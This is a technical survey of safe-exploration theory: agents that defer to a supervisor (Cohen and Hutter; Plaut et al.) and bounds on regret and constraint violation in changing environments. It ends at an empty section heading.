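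## Can asking a supervisor replace risky exploration?

Once an action's safety certificate has expired, an agent may have no safe way to try that action again. It can instead ask a supervisor, meaning a human or trusted policy that can choose or show an action. Unlike forced exploration, this doesn't require the agent to try something that may be unsafe. In two lines of theory, an agent can provably learn this way while asking less and less often. But if the world changes, an agent that rarely asks may not find out that the right action has changed too.

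### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed for worlds in which nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. The models have prior weights that add up to 1. After each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of models that predicted the outcome well and lower the others.

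Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the models with the largest weights until together they hold more than a share β of the total. If four models have weights of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first two, and an agent with β = 0.98 considers the first three.
2. It works out each policy's expected future reward under every model in this set and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
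3. It decides whether to let the supervisor act instead. It draws one world-model and one model of the supervisor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward that supervisor would earn in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers. It also defers if its own worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the supervisor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes worth at least as much as the supervisor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent as unlikely as they wish to be the first to cause a given event by setting β high enough. This result holds for any event in a broad class, provided the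 event has never happened before.

The agent can also outperform its supervisor. In one example, the supervisor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, although one action gives twice as much reward as the other. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

For an event E, such as a rover driving off a cliff, the agent's list includes a "doomsday model" that is identical to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the doomsday model and the true model make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other, and the doomsday model's weight stays at a constant fraction c of the true model's weight.

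As long as the agent considers the doomsday model, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst case of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a better worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the supervisor.

The models that the agent ignores hold less than 1 − β of the total weight, so the doomsday model stays in the set while its own weight is at least that large. The true model starts with weight w. Unlucky observations can lower this weight, and the doomsday model's weight falls with it. But the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is therefore at least

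1 − (1 − β) / (c·w).

With w = 0.01, c = 0.1 and β = 0.9999, the doomsday model starts with a weight of 0.001. The agent can start to ignore it only if this weight falls to about 0.0001, a tenth of its starting value, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent. So an agent that considers 99.99 percent of its beliefs is guaranteed only a 90 percent chance of never ignoring the doomsday model. With β = 0.999, it has no guarantee.

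Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the supervisor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If w rises to 0.5, the guarantee in the example rises to 99.8 percent.

However, c depends on the event. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra binary digit in its description, and describing E takes 20 extra digits. Then c is about one in a million, and even with w = 0.5, a 90 percent guarantee requires a β of about 0.99999995. The theorem covers failures that the designers can't describe, but they don't know c for such a failure, so they can't tell whether their β is large enough. No fixed β can protect against every new event, because almost everything an agent does is unprecedented under some description. For example, if an agent has used setting 2 of the stimulator 100 times, using it for the 101st time is a new event.

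### The guarantee in a changing world

Cohen and Hutter's world-models may depend on the whole history, unlike SafeOpt's fixed functions, so the agent's list can include worlds that change. The agent's worst case can therefore include an electrode shift that hasn't happened yet.

The agent eventually stops allowing for such a shift, though. Suppose half the prior weight is on a world in which the electrode never shifts, and the other half is spread over worlds in which it shifts just before session n, each with weight 1/(2n(n + 1)). If each good session rules out an earlier shift, the world without a shift has (t + 1)/(t + 2) of the weight after t good sessions. An agent with β = 0.99 then stops allowing for a shift after 99 good sessions, just before the real shift, which comes after session 100. An agent with β = 0.999 would still allow for it, but would keep doing so until it had seen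 999 good sessions. Until then, it might avoid setting 2 or call in the physician more often than necessary.

The bound reflects this problem. The true world, with a shift just before session 101, has a prior weight of only about 0.00005, so with c = 0.1, even a β of 0.9999 guarantees nothing. An agent whose list omitted that world would have no guarantee at any β.

The agent must also be able to use the history and its next action to work out, within limits on computing time, whether the event is about to happen. "Using setting 2 after a reading below 5" qualifies, and if this has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid it or ask. "Using setting 2 after the electrode has moved" doesn't qualify if the move left no trace in the agent's records.

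The protection covers only the first occurrence. If the physician uses setting 2 once after a low reading, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same. And 100 safe uses of setting 2 are a precedent for using it again, even though the conditions that made them safe may no longer hold.

Nobody can run this agent in a realistic world. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm, but say it is tractable only when the set of models is very simple. They also give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its supervisor or how many questions it asks before then.

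### Learning from similar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the Bayesian calculation. At each step, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks for help. An action's payoff is the chance, between 0 and 1, of avoiding catastrophe in that step if none has happened yet. The product of all payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. If the payoff is 0.999 at every step, that chance falls to 37 percent over 1,000 steps.

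The agent never observes payoffs, only the supervisor's answers. Its total regret is the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. This is much stronger than the usual requirement that average regret per step approach zero.

To reuse answers, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. If π(x) is the supervisor's action for input x and μ is the payoff, then for any other input x′

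|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

This means that an action the supervisor would take in a similar situation is almost as safe in the current one. This rule compares situations, whereas SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule compares actions. The agent only has to measure how far the current input is from those it has asked about, and it doesn't need to know L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps in which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, there are worlds in which its regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. This means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the supervisor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and decides by coin toss which of two actions is right in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

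For example, in a run of a million steps with 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections, and there it guesses wrong half the time. A wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

### When the supervisor's policy is simple enough to learn

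The result is better if the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The better result requires that the class have a finite VC dimension and that the inputs not be too concentrated in a small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must meet a stricter condition.

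The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, or for a finite set of policies that approximates the class. At each step it asks the supervisor with a fixed probability, and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action from the supervisor's. Otherwise it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and finds the nearest input for which the supervisor gave the action that policy chooses. If that input is too far away, it asks. The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Total regret and the share of steps with questions then approach zero as runs get longer.

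*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that move between states and can't undo their mistakes. It illustrates the difficulty with a world where one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, an agent can't tell which is which.

The proof builds on the earlier result. The agent doesn't see payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. A guarantee that it avoids catastrophe for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization also covers functions that penalise drifting into states the supervisor would rarely reach. The states it visits must therefore resemble the supervisor's, and so must its reward. The reward it loses over T steps is at most T + 1 times the sum of its extra risks in the catastrophe problem.

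According to the theorems, the agent's questions become rare, but this can take an extremely long time. The table shows how often the agent asks at random in a run of a million steps, calculated from the formulas in the two papers. It doesn't include the additional questions the agent asks about unfamiliar situations.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
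| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten numbers, which is few for a robot, the agent still asks in more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their bounds barely improve with longer runs when there are many dimensions. They also note that the method assumes the agent can measure similarity perfectly, although detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem in machine learning.

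### What a fixed supervisor policy can respond to

Both approaches assume that the supervisor follows a fixed policy, which is a rule that turns information into actions. The supervisor can still respond to any change that shows up in that information.

Suppose a car's state includes how wet the road is. A driver who brakes 25 metres before an obstacle on a dry road and 50 metres before it on a wet one then follows a single policy. On the first wet day, the state is unlike any the agent has asked about, so the agent asks the driver. If the state leaves out wetness, the driver gives different answers in situations that look the same to the agent, and the theorems no longer apply.

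In Cohen and Hutter's model, the supervisor's policy can depend on the whole history, including its length. A supervisor who switches to a new rule at step 1,000 therefore still counts as following one policy. But the supervisor cannot use information that the agent lacks. A physician who responds to swelling around the electrode that the agent can't detect would break this assumption, although a physician's advice is most valuable in such cases.

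The 2025 theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same range of consequences. If brakes wear out, for example, the state has to include their condition.

### When the answer changes after questions have become rare

If the right action changes without any sign in the state, two kinds of record go stale in the algorithms by Plaut and colleagues. Entries in the list of answered situations never expire, so an old situation still counts as familiar. The policy weights also reflect all earlier answers equally.

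For example, suppose the 2025 algorithm, with one number per state, has two candidate policies that disagree in every situation. In a run of a million steps, it asks the supervisor at random in about 3 percent of steps. After 100,000 steps, about 3,200 answers support the old policy. If the supervisor then switches to the new policy, that policy needs about as many answers to catch up, which takes another 100,000 steps. In familiar states, the algorithm also takes its own action even when it asks at random, so it may act wrongly even after receiving the right answer.

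If designers don't know how long the run will be, they can restart the algorithm in successive periods, each twice as long as the last. In the same example, the share of random questions falls from 18 percent in a period of 1,000 steps to 3 percent in a period of a million, so a change late in the run takes longer to detect.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can start asking more often again. If the change lowers its rewards, the weights shift towards models that fit the lower rewards, and the agent may find that the supervisor would do better. But if the change affects only actions the agent isn't using, it may not ask for a long time. Suppose only one world-model and one supervisor-model, each with a weight of 0.01, together imply that asking would help. The agent draws both in one step out of 10,000. If they imply a gain of 0.2 and the random hurdle is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the gain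 exceeds the hurdle one time in ten, so the agent asks about once every 100,000 steps.

Designers could make old answers expire by treating time as part of the state. If each step adds 0.05 to the distance and the agent asks when the nearest answer is more than 0.5 away, an answer lasts 10 steps, much like a certificate with a drift rate. But the agent needs new answers for as long as it runs. The bound on the number of questions also grows with the spread of the states, and since time keeps increasing, the bound eventually exceeds the number of steps and becomes useless.

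### What a minimum rate of questions costs

A simpler remedy is for the agent to keep asking the supervisor at some minimum rate. Suppose a change raises the risk of harm from the agent's usual action to 0.1 percent per use, and the agent switches after three answers that disagree with it. If it asks at every 100th step, it may take the outdated action up to 297 times before it switches, with a 26 percent chance of harm. If it asks at every 10th step, it takes the outdated action at most 27 times, and the chance of harm falls to about 3 percent. Asking at every 10th step takes 1,000 questions per 10,000 steps instead of 100.

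If the agent must ask questions at some minimum rate, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the run, so the agent never stops needing the supervisor. This seems unavoidable when changes keep coming at a steady rate and the agent can detect them only by asking, because an agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero will eventually miss most of the changes.

The agent can ask fewer questions by increasing how often it asks only when the answers differ from what it predicted. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies this to robots that learn from a person. The robot puts an interval around its planned action. The interval grows when the person's action falls outside it and shrinks a little when the action falls inside. The robot asks for help when the interval is wide.

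In a simulated task, a person showed the robot where to put a cup and later changed the location. The person stepped in on a random 20 percent of steps, whether or not the robot asked for help. When the location changed, the share of steps with human help immediately rose to about 60 percent. It stayed near 30 percent for a method that asked for help when several copies of the learned policy disagreed. Those copies had all learned from the old demonstrations, so their outputs were unlikely to differ. The robot also kept only its 300 most recent examples for retraining, so outdated answers eventually dropped out.

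The minimum rate matters here, because without any answers the interval would never change. Zhao and colleagues bound the gap between the share of the person's actions that fall outside the interval and the share that the designer allows. With a fixed step size γ, errors of at most B and an answer in a share p of steps, the bound after T steps is

(B/γ + 1/p) / T.

If B/γ is 10, the robot needs 300 steps to bring this bound down to 5 percentage points when p = 0.2, and 2,200 steps when p = 0.01. The bound can hold only on average, because a robot that happens to get no answers learns nothing. The bound limits how often the interval misses but not how much harm a miss causes.

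*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that can answer a question itself or pass it to one of several experts. Experts come and go, and their accuracy can drift. The system learns only whether the answer it used was right, so it sometimes chooses at random. Over T steps, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule by at most an amount proportional to T^(2/3), or to √T under an extra condition on the system's scores. For a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

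However, the random choices include the system's own possible answers, so it sometimes guesses. A pessimistic agent could choose at random only between taking an action that still has a certificate and asking the supervisor. It would then learn less about other actions, but the minimum rate would take up the supervisor's time rather than reduce safety.

### When the supervisor is out of date

Neither theory promises that the agent will be safer than its supervisor. In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, payoffs may change over time while the supervisor's policy stays the same. Suppose the supervisor's usual action becomes dangerous, with a payoff of 0.99, meaning a 99 percent chance of getting through each step, and the supervisor doesn't notice. The supervisor and an agent that copies the action each have a 13 percent chance of getting through the next 200 steps, but the agent's regret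 is zero because it does as well as the supervisor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no supervisor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

An outdated supervisor can also undermine the protection in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. The theorem doesn't rule out the supervisor causing a catastrophe, and once the supervisor has caused one, the agent may repeat it.

An agent can't learn safely from a supervisor who doesn't know that the usual setting now does harm. A supervisor who hasn't heard of a better setting does less damage, because the agent can still learn from them. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can outperform its supervisor, provided that the supervisor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

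A supervisor's accuracy can also change over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues train a system that uses the time and an expert's recent record to decide when to rely on that expert.

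They tested it on an image task with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, the human–machine team's accuracy was 90.4 percent with a system that ignored time and 93.7 percent with theirs. It was still 93.3 percent without any feedback on the expert's answers, so most of the gain came from training on the usual pattern. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped in a way that wasn't in the training data, but it still added at most about 0.6 points.

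Mou and colleagues point out that a system which rarely asks an expert can't detect when the expert recovers, so they suggest asking now and then. For a pessimistic agent, this could mean checking a tired supervisor's advice in situations where the agent already knows a safe action, so that a wrong answer does no harm.

When a supervisor disagrees with the agent, the world may have changed, the supervisor may want something different, or the supervisor may be wrong. The robot in the study by Zhao and colleagues follows the person in every case, which makes sense when the person decides where the cup goes. But whether an action is safe doesn't depend on what the supervisor wants. If a physician warns against setting 2, the agent can withdraw its certificate at once, because a needless withdrawal usually loses only some reward as long as another safe option remains. If the physician recommends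 setting 2 while recent readings show harm, the agent should not renew the certificate on that advice alone, since the physician may not know that the electrode has moved.

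## What can be guaranteed over the long run when safety limits change?

An agent that can't re-test its actions or ask for help often enough will sometimes break a safety limit. Many theorems about changing environments therefore only bound how much the agent breaks its limits over a whole run, rather than guaranteeing that it never does. How much protection such a bound gives depends on how violations are counted.

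### Three standards

Suppose the stimulator runs for four episodes of one session each, and a score below 5 means harm.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Shortfall (+) or surplus (−) | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Safety at every step requires a score of at least 5 in each session, so this record fails twice. Uncancelled violation adds up the shortfalls and ignores the surpluses, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. Cancelled violation lets surpluses offset shortfalls, which gives 0 here, so the record passes even though two of the four sessions harmed the patient.

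Theorems about total violation usually show that it is sublinear: it grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average per episode falls towards zero. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) points out that this still allows violations in individual rounds, even if extra safety in one round can't offset a violation in another.

Cancellation is common because the standard primal-dual algorithms tend to correct violations after they happen. They apply a penalty to violations, raising it after a shortfall and lowering it after a surplus. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that all earlier regret bounds for such algorithms allowed cancellation. Those bounds guaranteed the safety of the final mixture of policies, but not of the agent's behaviour while it was learning. Müller and colleagues proved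 the first sublinear bound that does not allow cancellation, but their proof does not cover changing environments.

### What safety at every step requires

TVSafeOpt guarantees safety at every step under bounded drift, but its reward guarantee applies only if the changes stop. Hamoud and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee while the changes continue, but their agent has much better information. After each round, it learns the exact loss and safety value of every action, including those it didn't take. They also assume that the safety function g, which must stay at or below 0, changes by at most δ per round, that the agent knows a safe first action, and that every round has some action that is safe by a margin.

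In its simplest form, their method solves the previous round's problem with a tighter limit. The agent picks the action with the lowest loss in round t − 1 among those with

g(x, t − 1) + δ ≤ 0.

Since g can rise by at most δ before the next round, the chosen action is still safe when the agent takes it.

Regret, measured against the best safe action in each round, is at most of order √((V_f + V_g)·T). V_f is the total change in the losses, and V_g = δ·T is the most that the safety function can change. If the losses stay fixed and δ is 0.01, the bound, ignoring constants, is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds and 100,000 for a million, or 0.1 per round in both cases. Steady drift doesn't threaten safety here, but the bound on regret per round doesn't improve as the run gets longer.

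### A budget for the total amount of change

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies agents that move between states while the rewards, the safety values and the effects of actions all change. Variation budgets limit these changes. Each budget caps the sum of all changes from one episode to the next over the whole run, so a budget of 8 allows eighty changes of 0.1 or eight changes of 1. Rewards, safety values, transition probabilities and the best policy each have their own budget.

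Unlike a drift rate, a variation budget allows change at any speed. The electrode's overnight shift would use up 3.3 units of the budget, but only once.

The agent maximises reward plus μ times safety, where μ is the price of violations. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the price changes after each episode according to

μ_new = max( 0, μ + η·(b − V) ),

up to a fixed maximum. Here b is the required safety value, V is the estimated safety value of the current policy, and η is a step size.

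To keep up with change, the agent discards its old data at fixed intervals and resets its policy on a separate schedule. For small problems with a finite list of states, the simpler version resets the policy every (T/B)^(2/3) episodes, where T is the total number of episodes and B is the combined variation budget. With 1,000 episodes and a budget of 8, that means every 25 episodes.

These resets would be unacceptable for a pessimistic agent, because each one makes the agent choose among all actions with equal probability in every state. The algorithm also adds an uncertainty bonus to its estimates of reward and safety, so it is optimistic about both. It limits total violation by learning from mistakes rather than by certifying actions beforehand.

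The proof needs one of two conditions:

- **Known local budgets.** The agent knows how much the safety values and transition probabilities can change between one restart and the next, and some policy meets the limit in every episode. Ding and Lavaei suggest this for supply chains and energy systems, where forecasts of demand are usually available.
- **Known slack.** In every episode, some policy beats the required safety value by at least γ, and the agent knows γ. It doesn't need to know which policy this is, and the policy can differ between episodes.

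Slack limits how large the safety penalty needs to be. If a policy could only just meet the limit, the right penalty might be very large, and small errors in the safety estimates would then have large effects. When the slack is unknown, the algorithm therefore adds a term that pulls the penalty down and uses the local budgets to correct its safety estimates.

With known slack and a finite number of states, both regret and cancelled violation grow no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows growth rates without constants, with the average per episode in brackets.

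| Condition | Growth of total violation | 1,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known slack, finite list of states | T^(2/3) | 100 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Either condition, states described by features | T^(3/4) | 178 (18%) | 31,623 (3%) |
| Known local budgets, finite list of states | T^(3/4) to T^(5/6) | 178 to 316 (18% to 32%) | 31,623 to 100,000 (3% to 10%) |

The range in the last row reflects a choice, because settings that reduce the bound on violation raise the one on regret.

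The factors that multiply the run-length term in the bound matter a great deal in practice. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a slack of 1 and a combined budget of 1, these factors in the theorem for known slack multiply to about 1,850, even without the constants and logarithms that the theorem omits. Since violation cannot exceed 10 per episode, the bound is uninformative until the run is longer than about six million episodes.

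The bound also grows with the cube root of the variation budget. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, the budget grows in proportion to T, so the bound grows as T^(2/3) · T^(1/3) = T. The bound on average violation then stops falling, however long the agent learns.

For bandit problems, *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) bounds cancelled violation, a total in which later surpluses can offset earlier violations, at about √T over T rounds. The bound requires that some fixed choice, possibly a random mix of actions, meets the safety limit with slack in every round. Because of the offsetting, it doesn't rule out individual violations, and the paper notes that even rare ones can do serious damage in its intended applications.

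### When limits change arbitrarily

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that if nobody can bound the change, no agent can always keep both regret and violation sublinear, even if surpluses cancel shortfalls. Their proof uses a game with two actions, called bold and cautious here, and two kinds of day, in which the average penalty must not exceed 0.

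| | Good day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Cautious action | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The comparison policy is the best fixed mix of the two actions that meets the limit on average over the whole run, chosen with advance knowledge of the share of bad days. If at most half the days are bad, it can be bold every day, because the good days cancel the penalties from the bad ones.

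The agent must decide without this knowledge. Suppose the first 100 days are all bad and the agent is bold on 75 of them, which brings its total penalty to +50. If the bad days continue and the agent doesn't change its behaviour, it breaks the limit. But if 100 good days follow and the agent is bold on all of them, it ends with a reward of 150, while the comparison policy has 200. The agent was right to be cautious given what it knew, but it can't recover the reward it gave up.

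An opponent can repeat this forever. It sends bad days until the agent has been bold on no more than three quarters of all days so far, then sends enough good days to even out the total. If the agent's share of bold days stays above three quarters, the bad days never end and its average penalty stays at about 0.5 or more. Otherwise, its average reward repeatedly falls to 7/8 or less when the comparison policy's average is 1.

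Mannor and colleagues also show that an agent in this game can guarantee that it meets the limit and earns an average reward of 1 minus the share of bad days. No agent can guarantee more for every possible share of bad days. With half the days bad, the guaranteed average is 0.5.

Later researchers avoided the impossibility by comparing the agent with a weaker policy. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, use the best fixed action that meets the limit in every round. Against this standard, they achieve regret of order √t and uncancelled violation of about √t after any number of rounds t. These guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses the limits, but the functions must be convex, and the agent must learn them after each round. In the game, the best fixed mix with an expected penalty of at most 0 every day is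 bold half the time. When half the days are bad, this mix earns an average reward of only 0.25, so it is much easier to match.

Another option is to aim for only part of the best possible reward. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, guarantee a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without safety limits, where ρ is the slack. With a slack of 0.25, that is 20 percent. Under arbitrary change, though, their bound on violation allows safe episodes to offset unsafe ones.

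### Guarantees that weaken as the limits move

Guarantees can weaken gradually as an environment moves from fixed to arbitrary. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues keep the demanding comparison policy from the impossibility result. They prove that regret and total constraint violation are both of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes and C measures how far the rewards and constraints depart from fixed ones. They don't let safe episodes cancel violations because, in their example, avoiding one collision doesn't repair an earlier crash.

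C measures how far the environment departs from a fixed one. It is the larger of two totals, one for the safety limits and one for rewards. The total for the safety limits is the sum of each episode's distance from the single set of average costs that best fits the whole run. The total for rewards is calculated the same way.

C and a variation budget measure some changes very differently. Suppose an action's average cost is 0.2, except for 100 of 10,000 episodes when it is 0.6. Then C is 40, less than √T = 100, so the disturbance barely affects the guarantee. If the cost instead rises to 0.6 halfway through and stays there, C is 2,000. The variation budget is 0.8 for the temporary change, because the cost rises by 0.4 and then falls by 0.4, but only 0.4 for the lasting one. The bound with C therefore suits brief disturbances, while a bound with a variation budget suits a lasting shift like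 the electrode's.

If the agent knows C, it adds C/N + C/T to the usual confidence interval for each cost, where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state. But it uses the lower end of the interval, so it allows any policy that might be safe. Suppose an action has had an average cost of 0.7 over 100 trials, the limit is 0.5, and C is 50 in a run of 10,000 one-step episodes. The added term is 50/100 + 50/10,000 = 0.505, so the agent treats the cost as about 0.2 or less and may keep using the action.

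As a result, overestimating change makes this agent less cautious, whereas it makes TVSafeOpt more cautious. Setting C too high allows more unsafe policies and worsens the bound on violation. The bound still holds if C is too low, but the agent may then exclude the best policy.

If C is unknown, the 2024 method by Stradi and colleagues runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on), and learns which copy to follow. A run of 10,000 episodes needs 14 copies. The method also requires a known lower bound on the slack.

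*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana et al., 2026) improves on this for bandit problems. Its C counts only changes in the safety limits, so rewards may change arbitrarily without weakening the guarantee. If the agent learns the safety values of all actions after each round, it achieves √T + C for both regret and uncancelled violation without knowing C or running several copies.

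The proof relies on the fact that a mix of the best policy and a strictly safe one always passes the agent's test. The share of the best policy in that mix can be at least

ρ / (ρ + 2C/t).

With a slack ρ of 0.5 and C = 50, this share is one third after 100 rounds and 98 percent after 10,000. So the agent's options come close to the best policy even though it never learns how much the limits have changed.

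If the agent sees only the safety value of the action it takes, violation is still of order √T + C, but the bound on regret rises to √T + C·√T. With T = 10,000 and C = 50, the C·√T term is 5,000, or half a unit per round. The agent must also first try every action about √T times, whether or not it is safe. With five actions and the same T, that is 500 trials. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable in this setting.

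Even "uncancelled" violation allows some cancellation here, because it uses each policy's expected cost. If a policy chooses with equal probability between an action 0.5 above the limit and one 0.5 below it, its violation is 0, although the agent breaks the limit half the time. If the theorem instead used the cost of each action taken, even the comparison policy could have total violation that grows in proportion to T.

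### When change looks like noise

Exact readings turn out to be important for uncancelled bounds. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, constructs two worlds that an agent can't tell apart. The agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. With noise of 0.5, the worlds are:

- In the steady world, x must never exceed 0.5, but each reading is wrong by +0.5 or −0.5 at random.
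- In the changing world, the readings are exact, but the limit on x jumps at random between 0 and 1.

Both worlds produce the same readings. In the steady world, an agent that always picks 0 gives up 0.5 per round. In the changing world, any x above 0 breaks the limit in half the rounds. The best compromise is x = 1/3, which gives a regret of 1/6 per round in the steady world and an uncancelled violation of 1/6 per round in the changing one. Over 10,000 rounds, every agent therefore has an expected regret or uncancelled violation of at least about 1,667 in one of the worlds.

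An agent that knows the noise is normally distributed, and knows how large it is, can slowly learn to tell such worlds apart. But Aggarwal proves that, in the worst case, the agent still can't hold both regret and uncancelled violation to a rate like √T or T^(2/3). This is a serious limitation for agents like the stimulator, whose readings are always noisy. The result doesn't contradict TVSafeOpt's safety guarantee, which assumes a known cap on the drift and allows a loss of reward.

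### When is a long-run total good enough?

A sublinear bound on total violation gives little protection when a single violation can be fatal. A bound of 10,000 units over a million episodes doesn't determine how large the violations are or when they happen. It could mean a shortfall of 0.01 in every episode, or a shortfall of 1 in 10,000 episodes, all near the start. The bound also assumes that the run continues after every violation, which isn't true if the agent has destroyed the machine.

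Suppose violation measures the extra chance of a fatal accident, and this chance is 1/(100·√t) in episode t. The average falls towards zero and is only 0.02 percent over 10,000 episodes. But the total over those episodes is about 2, so the chance of avoiding such an accident in every episode is about 14 percent. This is why Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk of catastrophe, not just the average, to approach zero.

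Uncancelled totals make more sense when each violation does limited damage that adds up. For example, a motor may wear a little each time it overheats. Cooler days don't repair that wear, but a limit on total overheating can keep it acceptable.

Cancellation is appropriate when a surplus makes up for a shortfall. Ding and Lavaei defend their measure using the examples of supply chains and energy systems, where they consider a policy safe if supply and demand balance in the long run. But storage is limited even in these systems. If a battery supplies one unit too little on each of 100 days and one unit too much on each of the next 100, the shortfalls and surpluses sum to zero, but the customers needed 100 units of reserve before the surplus arrived.

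Aggarwal therefore measures budget violation, the largest total shortfall over any run of consecutive rounds. This equals the reserve needed if the reserve starts full and surpluses refill it up to its capacity. In the four-episode example, it is 2. Unlike uncancelled violation, budget violation can be kept nearly as low as √T with noisy readings while regret stays of order √T. An engineer can compare the bound with the size of the battery.

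A machine can need more than one of these standards. A delivery drone might balance its energy use over a week, since it can recharge after a demanding flight, but it must keep a safe distance from people on every flight.

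## What if users, attackers or the agent itself cause the change?

Some environments change in response to the agent. A pedestrian may step back when a car speeds up, and loan applicants may rearrange their finances to satisfy a bank's new rule. The Sun's movement across the lunar sky, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a rover does. When the agent's actions do affect the environment, this undermines three assumptions that earlier methods relied on.

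The first is a bounded drift rate, or a cap on change per day. It works no better here than it did for the electrode shift, because borrowers may behave the same way for a thousand days and then change a great deal on the day the bank changes its rule. Knowing how much people's behaviour can change for a given change in policy is more useful.

The second assumption is that old test samples represent future conditions. Readings taken under one policy show how people respond to that policy, and collecting more of them doesn't show how people will respond to the next one. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes the same problem in power grids, where the controller shapes the conditions under which the grid must survive a component failure. Its remedy is to check a fresh sample from those conditions instead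 of relying on historical data.

A quiet period doesn't show that a system is safe. People who haven't yet found a way around a rule look like people who never will, and an attacker can wait. Monitors can also miss change when nobody is hiding it. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a monitor caught a 2.5 percent shift in how outcomes depend on inputs only 11.3 percent of the time within 2,000 checks. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns users of its own certificate that "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety", because unlabelled data can't reveal every kind of shift.

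### A car that changes how pedestrians walk

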